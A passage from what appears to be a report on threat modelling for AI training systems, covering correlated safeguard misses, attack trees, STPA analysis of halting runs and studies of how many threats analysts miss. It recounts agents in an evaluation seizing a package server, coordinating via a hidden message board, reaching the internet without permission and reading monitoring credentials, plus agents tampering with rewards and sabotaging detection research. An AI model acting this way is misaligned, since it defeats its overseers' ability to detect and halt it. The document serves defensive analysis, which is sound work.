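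Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often some real safeguards miss the same actions. The study tested AI judges and a set of 174 fixed rules, which match patterns in an action's text, on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 per cent. The rules missed 13.4 per cent. Paired with one of the judges, they would be expected to miss 1.4 per cent if misses were independent, and the pair missed 1.3 per cent.

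Yang converts these results into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate),

where the typical rate is the geometric mean of the separate rates. The two judges come to about 1.3 layers and the rules with a judge to about 2.1. A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by about a quarter, yet caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

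In these figures, a case sent to a human counts as caught. Nobody in the study was trying to beat the safeguards, but an agent that knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The July agents studied their grader for days, so the safeguards in a training system will probably be less independent than Yang found.

People who write software separately also make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Researchers have since found the same with programs written by different AI models. In one study, a majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. In the invented system, the grader and the monitor both use language models.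 If they share a base model, comments that mislead the grader may also mislead the monitor, and the tree should show that model as a shared leaf.

### Missing branches and guessed numbers

An attack tree contains only the steps that somebody thought of. Schneier suggests passing the tree to other people repeatedly over several months, but accepts that the analyst may still miss an attack. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, is more pessimistic and warns that "it is very hard to create attack trees". Nobody knows how many branches a node should have, so there is no way to tell when a tree is finished.

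Working in a large group may not help. Shostack describes a team that collected threats to elections but failed to sort them into trees in a group session, so individuals had to do it. Sorting threats is also difficult for a training system built by many teams, because no single person is likely to know every part.

Trees also grow quickly. The invented system has nine minimal routes because it combines three ways to get a score with three ways to get past supervision. A third requirement with three alternatives could raise the number to 27. A basic tree ignores the order of steps, which can decide whether a route works. In July, the tools for falsifying transcripts were no use to an agent that had already left evidence of cheating. Some analysts add a node whose steps must happen in sequence, which makes the calculations harder.

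The numbers in an attack tree are usually guesses. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) build attack trees for AI agents and have experts rate each step as low, moderate or high. They keep the ratings coarse to avoid suggesting more precision than the experts have. Their method takes the easiest alternative at each OR and the hardest requirement at each AND, which they acknowledge may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. They have tried the method only on a single agent, and expect that modelling groups of agents may require a way to show how a problem spreads between them.

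Defenders of attack trees can reply that the structure is useful without reliable numbers. In one of Van hamme and colleagues' examples, an outsider tries to extract customer records through a personal assistant program called OpenClaw. The tree shows that running the assistant's commands in a sandbox with no network access would not stop the attack, because messages are sent from outside the sandbox. The risk stays at 9, their highest rating in this case, and falls to 3 only when the owner also restricts who can receive email and filters links in the assistant's replies. An analyst could see from the tree, without any ratings, which routes the sandbox leaves open.

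This reply is convincing for shared dependencies, as long as the analyst names them consistently. If the tree for the training system had listed "grader's software altered" and "harness's software altered" as separate leaves, it would have omitted the package service and made the two failures look independent. A simple precaution is to list the services, accounts and models that each safeguard needs beside it, and look for repeats.

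### Borrowing branches from catalogues

Teams can take some branches of an attack tree from ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' behaviour kept by the US research organisation MITRE. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) recommends building a tree by brainstorming, then comparing it with the catalogue and keeping any threats the catalogue lacks. It gives the highest priority to attacks that are possible on the system and have already happened elsewhere, and medium priority to possible attacks with no precedent.

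That ranking makes sense for an office network, where attackers have left decades of evidence. It is riskier for a training system, because a message board on a package server would have had little or no precedent before 2026.

MITRE's ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes it as covering attacks with and against AI systems. Its tactics include gaining privileges, moving through the environment and manipulating AI systems or data. These tactics could prompt a team to add leaves such as R and W. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025, and introduces a grade for the evidence behind each technique. A later count by the training company EC-Council gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though it may count sub-techniques differently. Teams therefore need to check a tree based on last year's catalogue against the current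 one.

ATLAS can also help a team find what several routes have in common. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS, diagrammed how the steps connected and identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers relied on. This is the same search that picks out W in the invented system, but MITRE started from attacks instead of safeguards.

These catalogues may still be useful against AI attackers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (December 2026) that criminals' AI tools use familiar techniques but work faster and try a greater variety of attack paths. If that also holds for agents in training, the catalogued branches still apply, but agents will make more attempts and try more combinations. However, CISA's evidence concerns people directing AI against outside targets, whereas an agent in training starts inside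 the system. The separate MITRE collection on insiders, which Schechter and colleagues point to, is therefore worth consulting.

Catalogues are less reliable as a source of probabilities. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024), in *How hard can it be?*, generate attack trees automatically from ATT&CK and estimate a technique's likelihood from how often attackers used it for a given aim. They caution that the data cover only attacks that became public and do not show how often a technique succeeds. The first problem is especially serious for reward tampering, because most known cases come from a few companies' own disclosures.

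## Finding failures of supervision with systems-theoretic process analysis

The attack tree for the invented training system covers cases where a monitor or reviewer misses the misconduct, but not cases where a reviewer sees it and lets the run continue. Something close to this happened at OpenAI on June 27, 2026, when staff traced suspicious activity to agents in an evaluation and advised that nobody needed to stop it. Adding this failure to the tree is easy and would raise the number of minimal routes from nine to twelve. But an analyst who lists attacks may never think of it, because nobody attacks anything at that step.

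Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with decisions like this one. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), and safety engineers use it in aviation, car making, rail and defence. Its premise is that harm occurs when the people and programs controlling a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

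### From losses to loss scenarios

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. In the first, analysts list losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, and then hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. In the invented training system, one loss is a model that has learned to tamper with its reward, and the corresponding hazard is that the trainer uses a score the agent did not earn. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, here that the trainer must not use unearned scores. They should also list the loss of honest training work, because a reviewer can do harm by halting too many runs.

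The second stage is to draw the control structure, which shows the controllers, the commands they give, the processes they control and the feedback they get. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.

| Controller | Command | What it acts on | Feedback it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Halt the run | Agent sandbox and trainer | Alerts from the monitor |
| Trainer | Update the model | Agent | Scores from the grader |
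| Agent | Run this program | Task target | Results of earlier commands |

In this diagram, the grader and the monitor both provide feedback. The trainer relies on the grader's scores to determine which behaviour to reinforce, and the reviewer relies on the monitor's alerts to determine which runs to halt. Reward tampering corrupts the feedback to the trainer, and many forms of oversight subversion corrupt the feedback to the reviewer.

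This stage would also have revealed that the earlier data flow diagram has no arrow out of the human reviewer. Analysts must list what each controller can command, so they would notice a reviewer who can't command anything.

In the third stage, analysts consider four ways each command could cause a hazard. The controller might not give the command, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or hold it for the wrong length of time. Each case that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action. Three commands produce only 12 cases to check, but much of the work comes in the fourth stage, when analysts look for the causes of each unsafe control action. They call an account of these causes a loss scenario. For example, the feedback may never arrive, the controller may misunderstand what is happening, or the command may have no effect.

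A security analyst using STRIDE examines possible attacks on a part of the system, such as someone deleting entries from the alerts store. An analyst using STPA considers whether a command or piece of feedback is right for the situation. For example, supervision fails if an alert reaches the reviewer after the trainer has updated the model, even if the alert is intact and nobody has attacked the store.

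### Halting a run

The table applies the four questions to the command "the reviewer halts the run".

| How the command is unsafe | What happens in the invented system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reviewer reads an alert about tampering and lets the run continue | The trainer reinforces the tampering |
| Given wrongly | The reviewer halts an honest run, or halts the wrong one | Honest work is lost, or the tampering continues |
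| Given too late or out of order | The reviewer halts the run after the trainer has used its score | The updated model carries the behaviour into later runs |
| Held for the wrong length of time | The reviewer releases the run before anyone has repaired the flaw, or holds it long after the repair | An agent can exploit the flaw again, or the developer loses useful work |

Asking about timing reveals a weakness in the earlier safeguard that makes the trainer wait for the monitor. The monitor finishes when it has written its warning, which may be hours before the reviewer reads it, and the trainer can use the score in the meantime. The trainer should wait until the reviewer has dealt with every alert about the run, although each false alarm will then delay training.

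A reviewer who tries to avoid withholding necessary halts will order more unnecessary ones. Let p be the chance that an alert is genuine, C the cost of halting an honest run and H the harm from letting a dishonest one continue. Halting is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + H).

If failing to halt real misconduct does 50 times as much harm (H) as an unnecessary halt (C), the reviewer should halt whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. At that threshold, 50 out of 51 halts would be unnecessary. A reviewer who waits until misconduct seems likely would wait much too long. STPA does not supply values for C and H, so the developer has to estimate them and decide in advance how much evidence justifies a halt.

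A halt can also fail after the reviewer orders it. If it stops the agent but not the trainer, the trainer can still use the scores the agent has already earned. The reviewer also needs to know whether the command worked. The analysis therefore adds four flows to the drawing: a halt command to the sandbox, another to the trainer, and a confirmation from each. Even then, other agents can still find anything the agent left in the package service.

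### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

OpenAI's account of its own response includes four occasions when staff could have halted the agents, halted them sooner or kept them halted.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Unsafe action | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Halt not given | A clear warning to the leaders responsible for incident response |
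| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to agents using the board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | Halt not given | Apparently, the fact that agents had taken administrator control of the package server the day before |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed, two days after responders took the server offline | Halt released too early | What the agents had been using the server for |
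| July 19 | An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 | Halt given too late | Which evaluation had caused the unusual account activity |

The feedback did arrive on June 27. The responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network, but the on-call staff did not consider this dangerous enough to stop the evaluation. The agents kept using the server until it crashed a week later. OpenAI says the board's existence was not apparent on July 5 to the leaders responsible for detection and response, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

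The repairs of July 5 and 6 were sensible for a server that an intruder had compromised. Responders removed the shared login details from new runs, blocked the weakness they had found and restricted the requests agents could make, but this did not change what the agents were inclined to do. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, and the first successful one came just after midnight UTC on July 8. The failed attempts could have been a warning only if somebody was reading the log at the time.

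OpenAI was more cautious with another model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access only after building new evaluations, improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring, so the decision to end the pause depended on the model's behaviour as well as the safeguards around it.

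On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluation. By 14:43 agents were reading stored secrets, 956 in all, and by 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but the agents had come close to the feedback that any halt depended on.

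The full halt took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new launches of the evaluation by July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. A reviewer who believes a run has stopped therefore needs to check the machines to confirm it.

### Hindsight and the monitoring estimate

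These matches are weak evidence for STPA, because someone looking back at almost any harmful incident can find a command that a controller withheld, gave wrongly, mistimed or held for the wrong period. None of the four occasions is a clear example of a halt given wrongly, but an analyst determined to fill that row could argue that the July 5 repairs count because they targeted the server instead of the agents. The evidence would be much stronger if somebody had identified these failures in April.

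It is also hard to judge the June 27 decision without knowing how many similar alerts staff had correctly dismissed. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says they "should have".

Outsiders have little independent evidence about these decisions. METR's investigation did not cover the staff's response in May or June, or on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", but bases this on the company's technical report. According to The Decoder, METR says that independent researchers would need to interview staff to investigate such incidents thoroughly.

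OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate addresses feedback, not the decision to halt. Feedback was lacking because OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitors on the work it considered riskiest and left these evaluations uncovered. But an earlier alert would have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it, and staff did not stop the evaluation after receiving an alert on June 27.

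OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. These measures address cases where staff fail to stop an activity, stop it too late or let it resume too early.

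The 30-minute rule would have forced a pause on June 27 only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The responders knew the activity was real but misjudged its importance. OpenAI is therefore right to develop separate severity criteria, which will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a new central system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down. This protects against a halt command that never arrives, but it also lets a technical fault halt legitimate work. A 35-second shutdown would have made little difference on July 19 if, as seems likely, most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the evaluation.

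### Two studies of AI systems and a pilot at Google

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The threat is that the agent sends the company's code to outsiders. The analysis builds on a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, then focuses on one of each. The paper gives 15 examples of how four of the commands could be unsafe and traces four of these examples to possible causes.

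One of the four commands is to shut down the agent's deployment. Mylius's example of holding this command for the wrong length of time is a shutdown that lasts too long, whereas OpenAI's problem in July was a shutdown that ended too soon. The paper does not present its examples as a complete list, but the difference is a reminder that an analyst can ask a good question without thinking of every answer.

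Mylius reports that STPA identified technical, human, organisational and operational causes, and concludes that it can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. That conclusion is plausible, but the safety case used for comparison was a sketch that was not meant to be comprehensive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar results.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) develops prompts for finding the causes of unsafe actions in systems that contain AI. The prompts follow the parts of a control loop. Analysts consider how the controller makes decisions, what it believes about the process, how the process behaves, and whether commands and measurements arrive correctly and on time. The paper demonstrates the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

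They conclude that analysts can link the general ways of losing control to specific characteristics of AI. They also argue that STPA suits AI systems better than many traditional methods do, because a system can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. The OpenAI case partly fits this argument, because the June 27 alert worked and the failure was in how people responded to it. But the agents also exploited software faults, which conventional security analysis is designed to find.

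Both studies show that analysts can apply STPA to AI. However, neither had a second team analyse the same system using STRIDE, attack trees or another rival method, so they do not establish that STPA finds more than the alternatives.

The most practical evidence comes from a pilot at Google, which Falzone and Thomas described in 2021 and Mylius cites. Two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to look for problems with the reliability of a service. They found defects that, according to the quoted account, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if someone had done the analysis at the start. (Presumably, fixing the defects would have prevented the incidents.)

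That is a useful result for two people, but it depends on a judgement that the engineers would have found the defects without knowing about the incidents, and that Google would have fixed them in time. We also can't tell from the figure what the same engineers would have found by spending those months on another method. The pilot was about reliability, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that deliberately interferes with its supervisors.

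### The cost of the analysis

STPA may take too much time for some teams. The Google engineers spent a total of about 350 hours on the pilot if each worked on it one day a week, or nearly 900 if they worked half-time. The experts in the Toreon threat modelling projects spent an average of 69 hours on each. The systems were different and the Toreon figure leaves out the customers' time, but the gap is large enough to matter to a team that changes its training system every few weeks.

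Mylius replies that analysts can start with the most serious losses and reuse much of the work on other systems. They would still need a detailed control structure before they could focus on one loss. The effort is easier to justify for a command such as halting a training run, because many runs may depend on the same reviewers, alerts and stopping mechanism.

Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method try STPA on one threat. One or two people would do the analysis, and those who already work in system safety would need a few weeks of training first. The company would record the cost and compare the results with the hazards it had found by its usual methods. This would supply some of the missing evidence, especially if the analysts finished their own list of hazards before seeing the company's existing one.

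### A structure that changes, and an agent that adapts

STPA also depends on an accurate diagram of who controls what, and a training system may change quickly. Between May and July, OpenAI trained several new research models, rebuilt its package server and changed the login details that agents could use. OpenAI describes a related difficulty in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants structured safety arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

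Mylius argues that an explicit control structure makes change easier to manage, because analysts can see which commands a change affects. This helps with changes that the developer makes, but not with those the developer hasn't noticed. In July the agents gave one another orders on the message board, creating a chain of command that would not have appeared on any diagram of the intended system.

Barrett and colleagues say that their work does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems without a single controller. The first and last descriptions fit the July message board fairly well. Developers can partly compensate by treating any unexpected channel between agents as a reason to pause the run and redraw the control structure. Under that rule, the internal team's observation in late May would have been enough reason to do both.

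A more fundamental objection is that engineers designed STPA to prevent accidents. Unlike a faulty valve, an agent can change through training in response to its supervision. If an agent loses its reward when halted, training may favour agents that set off fewer alerts, including those that just hide their misconduct better. Feedback that was reliable when the analysts diagrammed the system may then become less reliable.

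Defenders of STPA can point out that its definition of a hazard already assumes worst-case conditions around the system, which can include a hostile agent. Mylius avoids the word "accident" so that the analysis also covers deliberate misuse, and Barrett and colleagues say the method applies equally well to security. Engineers have also developed security versions, such as STPA-Sec, in which analysts include deliberate interference among the possible causes of an unsafe action.

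These replies show that STPA can account for an attacker, but the analyst still has to work out what the attacker could do. A reviewer may fail to halt a run because an alert got lost or because an agent falsified the record that should have triggered it. The unsafe action is the same in both cases, but a more reliable connection would prevent only the lost alert. It would help to repeat the analysis after each major change in the model's abilities and to hold unannounced drills that test whether reviewers halt a run.

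STPA is probably most useful here when combined with the security methods. It can identify the feedback that a command depends on, and the team can then use STRIDE and attack trees to examine how an agent might corrupt that feedback. In the invented system, the decision to halt depends on four of the original 13 flows: the run record, the transcript copy, the warnings and the alert list. The first of these, the run record, starts in the area where the agent works.

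## How many threats such analyses miss

A team that has answered all 93 STRIDE questions about the invented training system still does not know how many threats it has missed. Researchers have tried to measure this for ordinary software by comparing teams' lists of threats with a reference list. They report recall, the share of real threats that a team finds, and precision, the share of threats on its list that are real. Low recall leaves routes of attack open, and low precision means the team wastes time on threats that do not exist.

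### Students with a checklist

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) followed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams used STRIDE to analyse a newspaper company's online publishing system. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, more training than most of Microsoft's own engineers received. Two of the researchers worked out which threats in STRIDE's published catalogue applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports against that list.

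The average team found 21 real threats, listed 5 wrong ones and overlooked 39. Precision averaged 81 per cent and recall 36 per cent. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or one every 33 minutes, and writing the threats up halved that rate. At 1.8 an hour, the eight hours needed for the 93 questions would produce about 14 correct threats.

Two of the ten teams raised the average recall considerably. One found 53 of 55 threats (96 per cent) and the other found 38 of 60 (63 per cent), while the remaining eight found between 13 and 37 per cent. The teams that spent longer did not find more threats.

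In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Recall was 31 per cent, precision was 76 per cent and the rate fell to 0.5 threats an hour. Their diagrams averaged 47 parts instead of 14, which may explain the slower work. The invented training system has 25 parts, which is between those two averages.

The students found STRIDE fairly easy and did not realise how much they had missed. They were weakest on denial of service, where they missed almost three times as many threats as they found, and on repudiation, where they listed about as many wrong threats as right ones. In a training system, denial of service includes overloading a monitor and repudiation includes missing transcript entries, so students with the same weaknesses would do worst on threats to supervision.

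Tuma and Scandariato later had 110 students compare the two ways of applying STRIDE, part by part and interaction by interaction. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the comparison with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system, nearly all in pairs (*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, 2022).

| Experiment | STRIDE variant | Correct threats per team | Precision | Correct threats per hour |
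|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato | Part by part | 14.3 | 62% | 4.35 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Interaction by interaction | 11.6 | 58% | 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Part by part | 5.3 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Interaction by interaction | 5.9 | 43% | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or speed, and the variant that did slightly better in the first did slightly worse in the second. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but the replication did not measure it. These results are therefore little help to a developer who wants to know which variant misses fewer threats.

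The hourly rates look better than 1.8 only because these experiments measured threats per team rather than per person. A pair that finds 2.5 threats an hour finds 1.25 per person. Precision was lower in the replication partly because the researchers counted a threat as wrong if the students gave no description or no assumptions. One team listed 70 threats, and the researchers counted 63 of them as wrong.

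### Professionals and vague threats

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed seven professionals at an automotive company working in two teams on a phone app that updates a truck's software. One team used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats by risk at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, which ranks the assets first and skips threats that do not affect the most important ones.

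The team using ordinary STRIDE listed 27 threats, of which 12 were correct and 15 were too vague to judge. One entry read only that the phone "can be hacked". The eSTRIDE team listed 13 threats, all correct. Eight were high-priority, compared with four for the STRIDE team. A longer version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter* puts the number of vague threats at 13 but counts all 15 as wrong, which lowers the STRIDE team's precision to 44 per cent.

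The longer version adds two teams of security novices at a firm that develops autonomous driving. The ordinary STRIDE team found 40 correct threats, 6 of them high-priority. The eSTRIDE team found 32, 15 of them high-priority. Four high-priority threats appeared on both lists, so the teams found 17 between them, and the ordinary STRIDE team missed at least 11. It could have missed more, because there may be high-priority threats that neither team found.

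These are small case studies, but they suggest that ranking assets early helps a team find serious threats when time is short. The approach is riskier for a training system, because the team has to know in advance which assets an attacker will want. A team that knew OpenAI's July grader ignored the transcripts could reasonably have ranked transcript integrity as unimportant and skipped the threat of falsified results.

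Vague threats also make it hard to interpret experiments that count threats without checking them. By count alone, the truck team with 27 threats would have ranked above the team with 13. Opdahl and Sindre had 63 students compare attack trees with misuse cases, written accounts of how someone could abuse a function of the system. The students tended to list more threats with attack trees, but Scandariato and colleagues point out that the experiment did not assess whether the threats were correct. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports that Karpati and colleagues saw the same tendency among practitioners, though the difference was not statistically significant.

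### Results in working organisations

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues measured what threat modelling achieved rather than what it missed. In 2017 they gave an hour's class on a method called Center of Gravity to 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. Each participant then identified the asset their work most depended on, considered what could disable it and planned how to protect it. This took an average of 37 minutes.

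The staff proposed 147 protective measures and judged about a third of them new. Two of the organisation's leaders thought 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats identified, but only 16 were detailed enough to carry out. Over the next 120 days, the measures the city adopted helped it stop 541 intrusion attempts, protected five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three flaws in a public web server.

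This is good evidence that threat modelling can lead an organisation to improve its security, but not that it finds most threats. The city detected the 541 attempts because it put 1,331 new sensors on computers it had not been monitoring. Outside researchers found the three flaws in a 24-hour trial that one participant had recommended, so the threat modelling itself had not identified them. There was no comparison group, and nobody counted the attacks that the plans had failed to anticipate. Counting them would be even harder in a training system, where an agent that successfully falsifies its transcript may leave no sign of the attack.

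For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. These organisations generally had no strict criteria for deciding when an analysis was complete. A session usually ended when the team had covered every part of the diagram or nobody could think of another threat. Stopping when nobody can think of another threat is unreliable if professionals are as unaware of their omissions as the students were.

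The practitioners also said that teams seldom updated their threat models, that the design documents they started from were often out of date, and that nobody systematically checked whether teams had acted on the results. Two thought it particularly useful to involve incident responders, but they rarely had time. The interviewees all worked in security, and the researchers had asked for people directly involved in threat modelling, so the study probably leaves out organisations that tried it and gave up.

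These habits would be a serious problem for a developer of AI agents. A threat model from April 2026 that showed OpenAI's package server only as a source of software would have been wrong by mid-May, when agents began using it to exchange messages.

### Where the right answers come from

Nobody has a complete list of the threats to a real system, so researchers have to measure recall against a substitute. Scandariato and colleagues used STRIDE's own catalogue and counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry there, so a real threat outside the catalogue would have counted against the team that found it. The students' recall of 36 per cent therefore covers only the threats that STRIDE is designed to find.

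Let c be the share of all real threats that the reference list contains. Then

true recall = c × (recall on the list) + (1 − c) × (recall off the list).

If the list contains 60 per cent of the real threats, and a team finds 36 per cent of the listed threats and no others, its true recall is 0.6 × 0.36, or about 22 per cent. A team that found everything on the list and nothing else would score 100 per cent, but its true recall would be only 60 per cent. In the invented training system, a STRIDE list would probably omit the persuasive comments, the badly set task and the reviewer who cannot stop a run.

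An expert panel's list has the same weakness if the experts use the method being tested. They will tend to include the threats the method brings to mind and omit others, which makes the method look more complete than it is. Experts can also disagree or describe threats at different levels of detail. They can make the method look worse than it is by filling the list with trivial threats that a sensible team would ignore.

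The level of detail at which threats are counted matters a good deal for tampering. Scandariato and colleagues gave a team full credit for a type of threat if it named one example, which left about 60 threats to find. Counting the same threats separately for every part of the diagram would have given an average of 214. Their choice was fair to students, who had learned to avoid repetition. But a tampering route runs through specific parts of a system, and a team that knows someone could alter data in transit may not have noticed that the agent can alter the run record.

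*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the known flaws in deliberately vulnerable software as its reference list, instead of relying on an expert's list. Each flaw is real, but somebody still has to judge whether a threat identified by the analysis describes it. The reference list is also incomplete, because it contains only the known flaws.

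### Language models as threat modellers

Adamov and colleagues used this approach to compare Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool with their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of a cloud application called AzureGoat and a practice banking application called VulnBank.

| Application | Known flaws | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, without extra documents | ThreMoLIA, best result |
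|---|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| VulnBank | 63 | 35 | 46 | 58 |

At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93 per cent), compared with 39 (56 per cent) for Microsoft's tool. VulnBank includes an AI customer service assistant with ten flaws. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, and ThreMoLIA's best runs covered all of them.

The recall figures somewhat favour ThreMoLIA because its best VulnBank result combines two runs that used extra project documents, which Microsoft's tool did not have. GPT-5 may also have learned about the applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark that has language models analyse cloud systems, raises the similar concern that many security tests do not distinguish memory from understanding.

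The larger gap is that Adamov and colleagues did not measure precision. They treated a threat as valid if it fitted a recognised category, even if it matched no flaw in the application. A tool could therefore raise its score by producing a longer list, and a developer cannot tell how much of ThreMoLIA's list is worth reading.

People might remove the false threats, but a language model's advice could also lead them to accept more false ones. Mbaka and Tuma have designed an experiment in which participants, some of them helped by a model, judge a mixture of real and invented threats. They expect participants who trust the model's first answer to accept more invented threats. They have tried the design on 41 students and plan to run the experiment with professionals.

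Other results are less encouraging than ThreMoLIA's. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human threat modellers. The tools performed poorly by comparison, especially at finding the threats that experts found. Newer models may do better, but the two studies also set different tasks. The flaws in a practice application are mostly well-known types, while experts may notice threats that depend on how a particular system works. A route through a package server to a grader seems closer to the threats that the tools missed.

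Combining several models may help. In *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026) found that groups of models simulating a team discussion could produce more accurate and more complete lists of privacy threats.

Some studies measure recall in classifying threats that researchers have supplied, which does not show how many threats a model would find for itself. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five language models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories, with a best accuracy of 72 per cent. Recall was the share of correct labels that a model assigned, and some models had higher recall and lower precision than others. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) sets models the same kind of task.

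*ACaM* (2026), the study closest to the subject of AI agents, describes a program that works out what an agent can do. It combines a language model with static analysis, which automatically inspects code without running it. The researchers scored the program with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On ten ordinary agents, the full program scored between 0.89 and 1.00, while a language model alone scored between 0.67 and 0.90. The researchers also planted flaws in 14 variants and tested whether the program could reconstruct the chains of steps that the flaws allowed.

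A developer needs to find chains of steps, and the scores suggest that a language model should have help from a program that reads the code. But the study is not about reward tampering. Code analysis would also have revealed little about the July agents' belief that a grader would read their transcripts, because that belief came from a published paper.

### Help from the same model family

A developer may get help with a threat model from its own best language model, which could belong to the same family as the agent under analysis. The simplest danger is that the two have the same blind spots. In Yang's study of safeguards, for example, the two AI judges often missed the same actions.

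A model might also leave out a route deliberately. The model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's 2025 experiment sometimes tried to sabotage research on detecting cheating. The same tendency in a threat modelling assistant would be hard to detect, because a missing threat looks the same whether the model concealed it or missed it. These studies contain no evidence that a model has deliberately omitted a threat, and ordinary mistakes are a more likely cause of any omission.

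One advantage of using a related model is that it may expect the same things as the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of adopting the agents' point of view was a fault in METR's investigation, but it could help a threat modeller work out what an agent might believe about its grader. If a developer had asked a related model which checks it expected in ExploitGym, the model's answer might have included the transcript check that did not exist.

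It therefore makes sense to let a related model add threats to the list but not remove any or declare the list complete. People and models from other developers should produce their own lists before seeing the related model's. Bissoli and colleagues found that models running on an organisation's own machines could match those running in the cloud, so a developer may be able to use another company's openly available model without sending that company confidential diagrams. The finished threat model describes the system's weaknesses, so developers should keep it out of training data and any store that agents can read.

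None of these studies compares a related model with an unrelated one. A developer could do so by giving both models the same system with known flaws to analyse, and checking whether the related model misses more flaws or different ones.

### From web and car systems to training systems

The findings about people probably carry over to AI training. There is no obvious reason why engineers would write clearer threats, or notice more of their own omissions, when the system trains an AI agent. The truck study also resembles a training run in that a driver is allowed to use the update app and may want to change a setting such as the speed limiter, much as an agent is allowed to use its sandbox and may gain from changing its score.

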